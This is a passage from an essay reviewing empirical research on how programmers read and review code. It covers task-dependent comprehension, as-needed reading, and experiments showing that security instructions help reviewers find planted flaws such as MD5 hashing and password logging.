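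The example questions differ in difficulty. One situation-model question is whether the program defines a class called "Schedule". Each class had its own files, so a reader could answer this by remembering a file name. One program-model question is whether the program contains a particular fragment of code, which requires an almost exact memory of a line or two out of 550. A researcher could reverse the result by writing harder questions about goals and easier ones about operations, without any change in what the readers knew.

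Comparisons within one kind of question are safer. If a group does better on situation-model questions the second time, and the two sets are equally hard, the group has learned something. But sets may differ in difficulty even when they are written to match. Burkhardt and colleagues wrote their questions in matching pairs, but on the first test participants averaged 33.8 of 54 right on one set and 37.5 on the other. About half the participants started with each set, so the difference should mostly have cancelled out.

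The same reasoning applies to Pennington. The error rates in her first study, from 15% to 34%, are for different kinds of question, so they depend partly on how hard each kind was. But her programs were so short that the questions were probably more alike, and the recognition test supports her conclusion independently. In her second study, the change between the two tests is more informative than the ranking on either one. However, everyone appears to have answered the same list first, so a difference between the lists could have contributed to the change.

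The example about the "Schedule" class also raises a doubt about the novices' improvement. Three of the six categories of situation-model question asked which classes existed and how they were related. Someone who has spent most of an hour choosing classes to copy or extend will remember many of them, whether or not they have thought about how a university works. The novices may partly have learned facts relevant to their task, as the readers in Klauer's comparisons did, rather than forming a different kind of representation. Breaking the results down by category, with questions about goals scored separately, would help settle this.

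### Where programmers look

Eye-tracking uses a camera to record where on the screen a person is looking, so researchers don't need to write comparable questions. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers read someone else's summaries of code and also wrote their own. Writing a summary affected which parts of the code they focused on. Both tasks involve summaries, so even a fairly small difference between tasks can change how people read.

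*Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) describes work on other tasks. In a study of review, programmers tended to read all of the code before concentrating on parts of it, and those who spent longer on a thorough reading found the defect more efficiently. In a study of summarising, programmers read from top to bottom only about 49% of the time. Reviewing may begin with a more orderly reading than summarising does, but these findings come from different experiments and measure different things.

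These studies support the idea that the task affects attention. They say less about what people build from what they see.

### When modifying code strengthens the textbase

Modifying a program does not always favour the situation model. Corritore and Wiedenbeck found the opposite with object-oriented programs, in an experiment they published in 1999 and summarised in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers* (2000). They compared experts in object-oriented programming with experts in procedural programming, the older style of Pennington's COBOL and FORTRAN programs, in which a program lists steps for the computer to carry out.

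After studying a program, the object-oriented and procedural programmers knew about the same amount about its goals and data flow. The object-oriented programmers knew more about its overall structure but less about its operations and control flow. They caught up on operations and control flow after modifying the program. In this case, modifying a program improved the programmers' textbase.

One explanation would fit this experiment, Pennington's second study and the novices in the reuse group. The program's style and the reader's experience determine what the reader learns first, and working on the program then adds whatever else the work requires. Pennington's programmers started with control flow and added goals, while Corritore and Wiedenbeck's object-oriented programmers started with the overall structure and added control flow. But more time with the program could also explain what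 they added, so a test of this explanation needs a group that keeps reading without a task.

Tasks with the same name can also require different knowledge. Koenemann and Robertson, whom Détienne quotes, observed that one modification may require only an understanding of how a piece of code works, while another depends on why the original programmer wrote it that way. To make the client-orders program print the total as well as the average, a programmer can find the variable `total` and print it with hardly any idea what an order is. To leave out clients who have closed their accounts, the programmer has to know what a zero in the list means and whether a closed account would also appear as a zero.

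How closely programmers study code they reuse varies in the same way. Détienne cites studies in which programmers who were still working out a solution looked for the reasons behind the code they wanted to reuse, including its constraints and the goals it served. But Burkhardt and colleagues mention a programmer whom Lange and Moher observed in 1989, who extended a large program mostly by copying and pasting and avoided studying the copied code in detail. That programmer had written the code and presumably understood it already.

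### What the programmer already knows

Apart from any difference in task, familiarity with a program's subject affects how people read it. Shaft and Vessey (1998), in *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge*, report that programmers generally work from the top down in a familiar field and from the bottom up in an unfamiliar one. Top-down readers start with an idea of what the program is for and look for code that confirms it, while bottom-up readers start with individual lines and gradually combine them.

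Shaft and Vessey later examined how this interacts with the task in *The Role of Cognitive Fit* (2006). In their study, 24 professionals who maintained accounting software worked on two COBOL programs of about 400 lines. One handled payroll, which was familiar to them, and the other analysed the quality of well water, which was not. They studied each program for 15 minutes and modified it for 35. Half made changes that mainly involved the program's goals, such as using a new input file to produce new information. The other half made changes that mainly involved control flow, such as adding a level of grouping to a report.

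The type of change had no significant effect on how much the programmers' comprehension improved, but the relationship between improvement and success on the task differed. When the change suited the way a programmer was expected to think about the program (goals for the payroll program, control flow for the wells program), those whose comprehension improved more also made more progress with the change (correlations of 0.49 and 0.52). When it did not, those whose comprehension improved more made less progress (−0.30 and −0.35). Shaft and Vessey suggest that in these cases, trying to understand the program competed with trying to change it.

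Each of these correlations comes from only twelve programmers, although the overall difference between the matched and mismatched conditions was statistically significant (p = .007). Shaft and Vessey also inferred how programmers represented a program from how familiar its subject was, without measuring the representation separately. They combined all kinds of question into one comprehension score, so their experiment cannot show whether a goal-related change improves knowledge of goals in particular.

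Ten of the 48 scores fell between the first test and the second. Shaft and Vessey think the programmers whose scores fell had concentrated on what the change required and could no longer recall parts of the program they had not gone back to. Programmers who modify code often read only what seems relevant, so a task can narrow their understanding as well as deepen it.

Détienne's general claim is therefore too strong. A task can lead programmers to build a situation model they would not otherwise build, but the clearest evidence comes from a small group of novices whose task required them to design something new. Experts may already have the situation model they need, and programmers have little reason to build one for a task they can complete without knowing what the program is for. Documenting code also does not reliably limit programmers to a textbase.

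In code review, what the reviewer has to work out and what they already know matter more than whether the job resembles documenting or modifying. Détienne allowed for this in 1996 when she distinguished the purpose prescribed for a reader from the purpose the reader adopts. She thought the second probably depends on the reader's expertise and working environment. Two people given the same instruction to review a change may therefore read it for different purposes, one to confirm that the code runs as written and the other to decide whether it does what the business needs.

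## Reading only what the task seems to need

A reader's purpose also determines which code they read. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, gives the example of someone who is correcting the format of a program's output and so never looks into how the program handles input or does its calculations. That person may know the printing code thoroughly without knowing how the program produces the numbers it prints.

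### Systematic and as-needed reading

Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, videotaped experienced programmers extending a program that managed personnel records. Later researchers usually cite the paper under the name of another author, David Littman. Some of the programmers read systematically, tracing data flow through the program to understand its overall behaviour. Others read as needed, concentrating on local behaviour to reduce how much of the program they had to study. Only the systematic readers modified the program successfully.

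Letovsky and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of causal knowledge. Unlike systematic readers, as-needed readers did not learn how one part of the program affected another, so they failed to notice that the code they were changing interacted with code elsewhere.

But the programmers chose their own way of reading, and the more capable ones may have both read more and made better changes. The program was only 200 lines long, according to Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, so reading all of it took little effort. The result also complicates Détienne's account, in which reading to do leads people both to build a situation model and to read only as needed. If she is right about both effects, the same purpose encourages people to work out what a program is for and to skip most of it.

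### One intention in several places

Scattered code makes such interactions easy to miss. Letovsky and Soloway's *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986) describes six professional programmers who were given 90 minutes to change a 300-line Fortran personnel database so that users could restore a record deleted earlier in the same session. Three of the six finished in time.

A delocalised plan is a single intention that a program carries out through lines in different places. One programmer ran into such a plan while writing the restore command, using the existing delete command as a template. The delete command contained this line:

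```fortran
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

The documentation described `NCHNGE` as the number of changes to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," the programmer said, and copied the line. But the program counts changes only to decide whether it needs to save the database at the end of the session, and it makes that decision in the main routine, which the programmer wasn't looking at:

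```fortran
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB(...)
```

Restoring a record undoes a change, so the new command should have subtracted one from the counter. The copied line adds one instead, so deleting and then restoring a record leaves the counter at 2 rather than 0, and the program saves an unchanged database.

Letovsky and Soloway believe the programmer would have got this right after seeing the line in the main routine. They distinguish a variable's role (what it holds) from its goal (why the program needs it), and the documentation gave only the role. Someone who knows only the role can follow every line that updates the counter and still not know whether a new command should add to or subtract from it.

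Experience did not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. Another line in the delete command set a record number to zero, and four of the six programmers visibly reacted to it. One was very confused and traced the value forward through the program until its purpose became clear. A more experienced programmer immediately gave a plausible but wrong explanation based on the documentation, and that programmer's version of the program later did unnecessary searches.

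Letovsky and Soloway suggest that programmers are most likely to accept an unchecked assumption when checking it would take a lot of effort, when it seems very plausible and when little appears to depend on it. They present this as a belief, based on a study of six people, and both of these mistakes only wasted computer time. Their study is better evidence of how such misunderstandings arise than of how often they do serious damage.

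### What twelve programmers chose to look at

In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), Koenemann and Robertson recorded selective reading in more detail. They gave twelve programmers a 636-line text formatter in Pascal, with 39 procedures and functions besides the main program. The code had no comments, but separate descriptions and charts were available. Each programmer made one of four changes: adding boldface, centring the headers and footers, changing how underlining worked, or changing the default footer.

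The programmers first read a summary of the program and all four task descriptions, and said how they would approach each task. After receiving their own task, they asked for one piece of code or documentation at a time and explained each request aloud. The experimenter wrote down the requests in order. This record showed what the programmers chose to look at, which a comprehension test doesn't show.

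On average, they looked at a fifth of the procedures and functions and less than a third of the lines. Nobody studied much more than half of the code, and one person studied about a tenth. They did not even come across the names of 24% of the procedures and functions. The task largely determined which code they read. Everyone working on boldface or underlining read the underlining procedure, and nobody else did. Five of the six people working on headers or footers read the procedure that printed them, and nobody else did.

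Koenemann and Robertson distinguish three grades of relevance:

- Directly relevant code is code that the programmer has to change or wants to copy from.
- Intermediate code is code that the programmer believes interacts with the directly relevant code. People studied it less often and in less detail.
- Strategically relevant material, such as a chart or the main procedure, helps the programmer find the other two kinds. People rarely tried to understand it in detail.

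The intermediate grade is the weak point, because programmers studied such code only if they had discovered that it interacted with the change and thought they needed to understand it. To a programmer who hasn't discovered the interaction, the code looks the same as unrelated code.

The programmers used names to decide much of what to read. One who had seen `putfoot` correctly guessed that there would be a `puthead`. Most of the procedures that nobody opened were small utilities with self-explanatory names, such as `max`, but some were complex and important to the program's purpose.

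None of the twelve read systematically. They generally did well but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson add that most of these would have been obvious at once if the programmers could have run their changes. As-needed reading therefore looks much less harmful here than in the study by Letovsky and colleagues, at least for programmers who can test their work.

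### What a diff leaves out

A reviewer often starts from a diff, which lists the lines a change adds or removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. A diff of the new restore command would include the copied line that adds one to `NCHNGE`, but not the line in the main routine that explains the counter, because that line didn't change.

A maintainer has to search for the right place to make a change and may come across related code on the way. A reviewer starts from a diff, in which the author of the change, whether a colleague or an AI agent, has already decided what is directly relevant. If the author overlooked a distant line that also needed changing, the diff won't show it. The reviewer can open other files, but needs a reason to suspect that they matter. Neither Letovsky and Soloway nor Koenemann and Robertson studied reviewers, so this is an inference from how maintainers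 read.

Opening the right file may not be enough either. *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (Robillard, Coelho and Murphy, 2004) describes a study in which five developers had an hour to investigate jEdit, a text editor with about 65,000 lines of code, and two hours to add an option for turning off automatic saving. One of those who failed scrolled to the method key to the task and paused with the word "Autosave" visible on the screen, but did nothing to suggest they had noticed it. The three developers with workable solutions had all reached the method by following a cross-reference, a link from one piece of code to another that uses it. Robillard and colleagues suggest that people discover relevant code only when they are looking for it. One developer's pause is weak evidence for a general claim, but it is a reason not to assume that a reviewer has considered everything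 they scrolled past.

### The purpose a reviewer adopts

Détienne based her distinction between prescribed and adopted purposes on Leplat and Hoc's 1983 distinction between the task people receive and the task they carry out.

All twelve programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's study had the same advice, to make the change in an efficient, structured way. One asked for an overview of the whole program first, saying aloud that they assumed "my employer wants me to do it right and not fast". For a fast job, the programmer explained, it would have been enough to look at a chart, guess where the program handled headers and footers, and start there.

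A reviewer can fill in an instruction in the other direction. Suppose someone adds a command for changing phone numbers to a Python version of the personnel database, and the reviewer has to check that the new command cannot lose anyone's data. The diff looks like this:

```diff
+ def change_phone(name, number):
+     record = find(name)
+     record.phone = number
+     print("Phone number changed.")
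```

The command finds the record, replaces the number and confirms the change. The names are clear and the code is short, so the reviewer approves it. But the command never adds one to the change counter. If a user changes a phone number and does nothing else in that session, the counter is still zero at the end, so the program does not save the database and the new number is lost.

Although this reviewer may sincerely believe they checked whether the command could lose data, they checked whether it looked like a normal change. They could answer that question without leaving the diff. The prescribed question would have led them to ask when a change reaches the disk, and so to read the main routine and the counter. Comparing the new command with the delete command would also have revealed the missing line, but someone who only wants to confirm that four lines look normal has little reason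 to read other code.

Détienne had no data on how often readers replace one purpose with another. But in any experiment on reviewing, if an instruction has no effect on what people find, they may never have adopted it.

### Programs too large to read

The usual defence of as-needed reading is that nobody can read a large program in full. According to *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987), careful line-by-line reading suits a 20-line program but is obviously impossible for a million-line one. Burkhardt and colleagues gave participants 35 minutes to study 550 lines. At that pace, reading jEdit would take about 69 hours.

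The defence works less well for the text formatter than for jEdit. Koenemann and Robertson attribute the lack of systematic reading partly to the size of their program, yet its 636 lines would take only about 40 minutes to read at the same pace. The programmers spent 28 minutes on average and could have read the rest by roughly doubling that time, but they did not think it worthwhile.

Karahasanović and colleagues tested the defence on a larger program, a library system with 3,600 lines of Java. Thirty-eight computer science students removed ISBNs from the system and then added borrowers' email addresses. The researchers called 22 students systematic because they tried to get an overview before changing anything, and called the other 16 as-needed readers.

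| | Systematic | As-needed |
|---|---|---|
| First task correct | 82% | 62% |
| Second task correct | 86% | 75% |
| Both tasks correct | 73% | 50% |
| Median time, first task | 53 min | 39 min |
| Median time, second task | 59 min | 70 min |
| Median time, both tasks | 112 min | 107 min |

Getting an overview took time at first, but the systematic students were faster on the second task. However, the students chose their own strategies, and the difference between 16 out of 22 and 8 out of 16 could easily be due to chance. "Systematic" is also defined more loosely here than in the earlier studies, since a student could qualify by reading the documentation or trying out the program. The results are therefore some evidence for getting an overview, but not for reading everything.

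The successful developers in the jEdit study did something similar. Two of the five produced good solutions in little more than half the time allowed. Both searched for particular names and followed cross-references rather than reading the program line by line, and they wrote down which methods they would change before editing any code. The two who failed looked at fewer methods during the first hour and relied more on scrolling and browsing. They were also the least experienced, so their way of searching may not have been the only reason they failed.

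As-needed reading can also suit the job. *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy* describes an engineer whom Singer and Lethbridge followed for two years at a large telecommunications company. For routine repairs, the engineer studied only the code needed for the problem at hand. For new features, the engineer tried to understand how the whole system fitted together, so that the new part would not interfere with the rest. Singer and Lethbridge conclude that the goal determines the strategy and that neither is better in general. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, likewise think that partial understanding may be more efficient for narrow tasks.

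The evidence is less clear on whether the gaps close over time. Corritore and Wiedenbeck found that programmers opened 75% of the files when they first studied a program of about 800 lines, and then 46% and 39% during two modifications a week or more later. Because different tasks led them to different files, they gradually built a broad view of the program. But the engineer at the telecommunications company tended to forget each partial understanding after moving on to the next problem. A reviewer who sees a few changes a month to a large system may be more like the engineer.

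The size of a program justifies leaving some code unread, but it does not justify choosing that code from the diff alone. Searching for every use of `NCHNGE` takes seconds, even in a very large program, and would have exposed the mistake in the restore command. The same method would not have worked for the phone numbers, because the new command never mentions the counter. To find that mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask when the program saves its data and search for the code that controls this.

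## Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

If reviewers often check only that a change looks normal, telling them what to look for should affect what they find. Researchers have tested this mainly with vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Security suits these tests because reviewers seldom mention it unprompted. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 people, most of them software developers, about how they review code. Only nine named security among the issues they focus on. After the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it.

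### Two planted flaws and four sets of instructions

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review a 160-line Java change online. Most had at least three years of professional experience. The change let users register for a web service, and it contained two planted flaws. In Python, the relevant lines would look roughly like this:

```python
# in the part that protects passwords
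HASH_ALGORITHM = "MD5"

# in the part that talks to the database
try:
    database.run(query)
except DatabaseError:
    log.error("Query failed: " + query)
```

MD5 is a hash function, which turns a password into a scrambled value so that the service doesn't have to store the password itself. It is very fast, so an attacker who steals the scrambled values can try enormous numbers of guesses. The other flaw is in the last line, which copies the failed query into a log file if the database reports an error. That query contains the user's email address and unencrypted password.

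Braz and colleagues told everyone to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. They assigned people at random to four groups. One group received no further instruction. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same security instruction and a checklist to work through. One group's checklist was general, with 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the change. The other group's was tailored, with seven questions, all relevant. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

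| Group | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Nobody found both flaws without the security instruction.

### What "eight times" means

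Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities. The odds of finding a flaw are the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it, whereas the probability is the number who found it divided by the total number in the group.

For MD5, comparing the group that had only the instruction with the group that had none gives

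ratio of probabilities = (25/41) / (7/33) ≈ 2.9

odds ratio = (25/16) / (7/26) ≈ 5.8

For the password leak, the same calculations give

ratio of probabilities = (19/41) / (1/33) ≈ 15

odds ratio = (19/22) / (1/32) ≈ 28

The published figure matches the odds ratio for finding at least one of the two flaws, with all three instructed groups combined. In those groups, 84 of 117 people (72%) found at least one, compared with 8 of 33 (24%) in the uninstructed group. The odds ratio is 7.95, but instructed reviewers were about three times as likely to find at least one flaw.

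The ratios for the leak are also unstable, because only one uninstructed person found it. If one more had found it, the ratio of probabilities would have fallen from 15 to under 8. Differences in percentage points are more stable, and by that measure the instruction helped about equally with both flaws (43 points for the leak and 40 for MD5). That is a large gain from a few sentences of text, although more than half of the people who had only the instruction still missed the leak.

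### Why the checklists added so little

Adding either checklist to the instruction made no statistically significant difference. The tailored list may have helped a little with MD5, and groups of about 40 people are too small to rule out a useful benefit there. Neither checklist showed any sign of helping with the leak, where all three instructed groups scored 46%.

This is odd, because the checklists drew attention to what the program writes to its log. One reviewer went back to the logging code after reading the checklist question and saw the problem. But a few people read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it. Others may have answered its questions from memory. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, and ten said they could have found the flaws without it.

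With MD5, the obstacle was more often a lack of knowledge. Asking about the hash function helps only reviewers who know that MD5 is weak or look it up, as some did. One reviewer had considered MD5 and thought it was a good choice.

The reasons people gave for missing a flaw fit this account. Among uninstructed reviewers who missed the leak, nine said they had been concentrating on something other than security, six said they had overlooked the code and four said they lacked the knowledge. Among instructed reviewers who missed it, only one cited a different focus, while six had again overlooked the code and four lacked the knowledge. For MD5, ten uninstructed reviewers and seven instructed ones cited a lack of knowledge or experience. The instruction apparently redirected people's attention but didn't supply the knowledge they lacked. However, people gave these reasons after seeing the answers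 and may not have remembered exactly what they had been thinking.

Some reviewers missed flaws because they made assumptions. One expected another part of the software to set the hash function, and another assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. The programmers Letovsky and Soloway studied made similar guesses about code they had not looked at.

### Warning reviewers after a miss

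A year earlier, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had tried a stronger hint. They gave 146 people a change to a Java program for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security at first. The program accepted user input without checking it, and there were two versions of this flaw.

In one version, the program pasted the user's text into a database query, so an attacker could type something that changed what the query did. This well-known attack is called SQL injection. In the other version, the program accepted any whole number as a quantity, including a negative one that would give the user an unfair advantage. On the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection, and 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity.

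Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the study was about security and that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. People who thought they had missed it could look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it (46%), compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity (13%). The other 60 people never found the flaw in their version.

Some of those 20 late discoveries may be due to a second look, because nobody reread the code without a warning. But a second look doesn't explain why rereading with a warning helped so much more with the textbook attack than with the obscure flaw. Reviewers who had missed the textbook attack were, if anything, likely to be weaker than those who had missed the obscure flaw.

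### Asking programmers for secure code

Programmers also respond to a security instruction when writing code. In a series of studies led by Alena Naiakshina, participants programmed the registration page of a website, and half were told to store the passwords securely. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) reports that no uninstructed participant thought the task needed a secure solution. Across two such studies with 40 students, none of the uninstructed students stored passwords securely, while 12 of the instructed students achieved some level of security. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that freelance developers also ignored password security unless prompted, and had a wider range of misconceptions about it than the students.

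Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the experiment with 80 freelancers in 2024 and told half of them to use an AI assistant. Of the 40 freelancers given no security instruction, 32 stored passwords in plaintext in their first submission, compared with 9 of the 40 who were given one. Freelancers told to use AI still needed the instruction, since 17 of the 20 who didn't get it stored passwords in plaintext.

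Yardim and colleagues then asked those 41 freelancers to make their programs secure. Of the 15 who had started with neither instruction, 14 then submitted a program that hashed the passwords. They could evidently do it, with whatever help they used, but had not treated it as part of the job. People also misjudge whether they would do it unasked. Of the 40 freelancers who had the security instruction from the start, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it, a far higher share than did so in the uninstructed groups.

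In a smaller laboratory study by the same group, one student asked ChatGPT for help, and its advice included using a secure hash function. The student followed all of the advice except the recommendation to use that function, and later said they would have stored the passwords securely if a company had set the task.

A programmer who has to store passwords securely can look up how to do it, but a reviewer has to notice a flaw in existing code. The password studies are therefore better evidence about what people treat as part of a task than about how they read.

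### Three explanations for the gain

These experiments counted the flaws people found or the secure programs they wrote. None measured what people understood, and a higher count need not mean better comprehension. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that people may use shortcuts to complete a task without understanding the code. At least three explanations fit the basic result, but they lead to different predictions.

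| Explanation | How the instruction works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper understanding | Reviewers build a better situation model | Better answers about goals and data flow, and more flaws found of every kind that depends on them |
| Search target | Reviewers know what to look for | Large gains for flaws with a familiar form, few for others, and more help from more specific hints |
| Responsibility | Reviewers accept security as their job | The largest gains among people who normally leave security to others, and little extra help from hints |

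The 2021 experiment counts against deeper understanding as the main explanation. To see the problem with the unchecked quantity, a reviewer has to think about what a negative number would mean for the employee and the company. A better situation model should help most here, but the warning helped much less than it did with SQL injection, which has a recognisable form.

The password leak fits this explanation better. A reviewer has to follow the flow of data to realise that the query contains the password and ends up in the log. Yet the one uninstructed person who found the leak seems to have recognised a familiar problem. This reviewer worked in a bank that warned staff about card numbers appearing in logs. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leak, but the effect of the instruction remained large after Braz and colleagues had allowed for time. The instruction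 therefore did more than make people read for longer, although they could have understood more in the same time.

Having a target to search for explains why warned reviewers found SQL injection so much more often than the unchecked quantity. The explanation also fits MD5, which someone who knows about it can spot by name. But it doesn't easily account for the checklists, which gave reviewers a more specific target and still didn't help with the leak. Perhaps the word "security" was enough to make reviewers think of things like passwords, queries and logs, so the checklists added little to what most of them were already looking for.

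Responsibility explains the checklist result more easily, because a list of questions adds nothing once someone has accepted the job of looking for flaws. It also explains why the freelancers hashed passwords as soon as they were asked. But people can feel responsible without knowing that MD5 is weak, and 45 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity still missed it after a direct warning. Also, only three uninstructed reviewers in the 2022 experiment said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility.

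Braz and colleagues also asked people whether they looked for vulnerabilities as part of their job. The answer did not significantly predict who found either flaw after controlling for other factors. This only indirectly tests whether responsibility explains the gain. If it does, the instruction should have helped people who already had this duty less than it helped everyone else, but the published analysis doesn't compare its effect on the two groups. A habit of considering vulnerabilities when writing code did predict finding the leak, and it had also predicted success on the first review in 2021.

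On balance, the data suggest that the instruction worked by giving reviewers something to search for. Few reviewers search for security flaws unprompted, perhaps because they don't see security as their responsibility. Braz and colleagues attribute their result to "mental attitude", a term broad enough to include both explanations. In Détienne's terms, the instruction changed the reviewers' purpose, but it is unclear whether it also changed the representation they built.

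No published experiment appears to have measured what reviewers understand after reading code for security. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) comes closest, but attacking a protected program is a different task from deciding whether to accept a change. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving the registration code to two groups, only one of them with the security instruction. They could then take the code away and ask questions like Pennington's, some about security, such as whether a password can reach the log, and others about the rest of the program, such as what happens when someone registers twice. If the instructed group did better only on the security questions, the instruction probably gave it a search target. If it did better on both kinds of question, it had understood more of the program.

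### When an AI wrote the code

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people review AI-written code with and without an instruction to look for vulnerabilities, either. The nearest is *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), in which 76 freelancers programmed password storage, most of them with a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5. Security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and official guidelines all improved the freelancers' awareness of security. But 32% of those warned about insecure suggestions still accepted weak code, believing it was secure.

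Accepting a suggestion resembles approving a change, and the flaw was the same one Braz and colleagues had planted. As in their study, a warning helped many people but could not replace knowing that MD5 is weak. The researchers chose the bad suggestion themselves, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary assistant would make it.

Several other recent studies combined AI assistants with a reminder about security, but none compared readers who got the reminder with readers who didn't. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) told all 159 of their developers to pay attention to security. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, while using Google's assistant Gemini made no significant difference. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) varies a security instruction across 400 AI-generated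 web applications, but the instruction goes to the AI that writes the code, not to a person who reads it.

Two of these studies suggest that mentioning security is not always enough. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers knew that the researchers would evaluate the security of their code. Only a few explicitly considered security while using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then observed them programming with an AI assistant. None of those they observed put a security requirement in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview.

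The people Bappy and colleagues observed were thinking about security, or had at least talked about it minutes before, but they still worked mainly on getting a program to run. The reviewers in the 2022 experiment could switch to looking for security flaws more easily, because they had no program to finish and their only task was to look for problems. A developer who reads an assistant's code while building something may be more like the people in the Bappy study. That study also found that engineers who use AI assistants now do much of their thinking about security when they review code instead of when they write it. The reviewer may therefore be the first person with a chance to catch a security flaw, and could miss it if they aren't looking for one.

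### What the instruction may cost

Telling someone to look for one kind of flaw could make them miss others. Klauer's comparisons suggest this, because readers with a stated goal learned more of what was relevant to it and less of the rest. There is little evidence from code review. In 2021, Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug, in which the program handled an unusual case wrongly. During the first review, 76 of 146 people found it, but nobody reported it when rereading the code after the warning. People who had already reported the bug had no reason to do so again, and the others were looking for a vulnerability, so they may have noticed the bug without mentioning it. The 2022 experiment can't show whether reviewers missed other kinds of flaws, because the only flaws planted in its code were security flaws.

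Asking reviewers to look for security flaws will probably also cause false alarms. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, and they may have stopped looking once they found it. Neither experiment reports how often people raised security objections to sound code.

That gap affects the main result too. A reviewer who objects to every line involving passwords will catch both flaws planted in 2022 without being any better at telling good code from bad. Schmalhofer and Glavanov avoided this problem in their memory tests by subtracting the "yes" answers to false sentences. The equivalent here would be to subtract objections to sound code. Some of the gain probably comes from a greater readiness to speak up. In 2021, three people who reported the SQL injection only after the warning said they had seen it the first time but had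 not been sure it was a real problem.

In ordinary work, the balance would also depend on how rare such flaws are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a flaw like the use of MD5, and a security instruction raises the detection rate from 21% to 61%, as it did in the experiment. Reviewers would then catch about 12 of these flaws instead of 4. If the instruction also led them to object needlessly to 5% of the 980 sound changes, a rate made up for this example, they would raise 49 false alarms to catch about eight more flaws. That could still be worthwhile for code that handles passwords or payments. For code where a vulnerability would do little harm, reviewers might make better use of the time by looking for ordinary bugs.

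## Which flaws need which kind of understanding

How much a reviewer's understanding matters depends on the flaw. Reviewers can learn from a security instruction to look for a weak hash function, but not what the program is for. Some flaws contradict only the program's purpose, so a reviewer who doesn't know the purpose has nothing to compare the code with. Others contradict the names on the same line. Four examples from the small client-orders program show this.

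### Four flaws in the client-orders program

The correct program prints 20, the average for the three clients who ordered something. Three of the flaws each change a single line:

```python
# Wrong operator
active = clients + inactive

# Skipped record
for quantity in orders[1:]:

# Wrong divisor
active_avg = total / clients
```

The other flaw is a leftover total. It needs a version of the program that stays running and produces the report every month:

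```python
total = 0

def monthly_report(orders):
    global total
    clients = inactive = 0
    # the rest as before
```

The `global` keyword makes the function use the total defined outside it, and nothing resets that total to zero between reports. None of the four flaws produces an error message.

| Flaw | What the program prints | What a line-by-line reader can notice | What shows that it is wrong |
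|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | 8.57 | More active clients than clients | The names alone |
| Skipped record | 25 | The loop leaves out the first item | The first item is a real order |
| Leftover total | 20, then 40 a month later | The function never resets `total` | The report covers one month |
| Wrong divisor | 12 | Two lines do the same calculation | The average is for clients who ordered |

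The wrong operator is the easiest flaw to see. Adding the number of inactive clients to the total gives seven active clients out of five, and anyone who reads the variable names as English words can tell that this is impossible, even without knowing why the company wants an average. If the variables were named `a`, `b` and `c`, the same line would look ordinary.

In the skipped record example, `orders[1:]` means the list without its first item. A reader with only a textbase can report this exactly and still not know whether it is a mistake, because many data files begin with a row of column headings that a program should skip. The COBOL original correctly leaves out its last record, which is only an end marker. But the first item in `orders` is a client's order for 10, so the program should count it. The reader needs only this one fact about the data, and the unusual notation gives them a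 reason to ask for it.

The leftover total takes more work to catch. The report is right in the first month, but if the clients order the same quantities in the second, `total` reaches 120 while the number of active clients is still 3, and the program prints 40. To predict this, a reader has to notice a line outside the function and follow the value from one run to the next. They also have to know that the average is meant to cover a single month, since a report on the year so far might need to keep the total.

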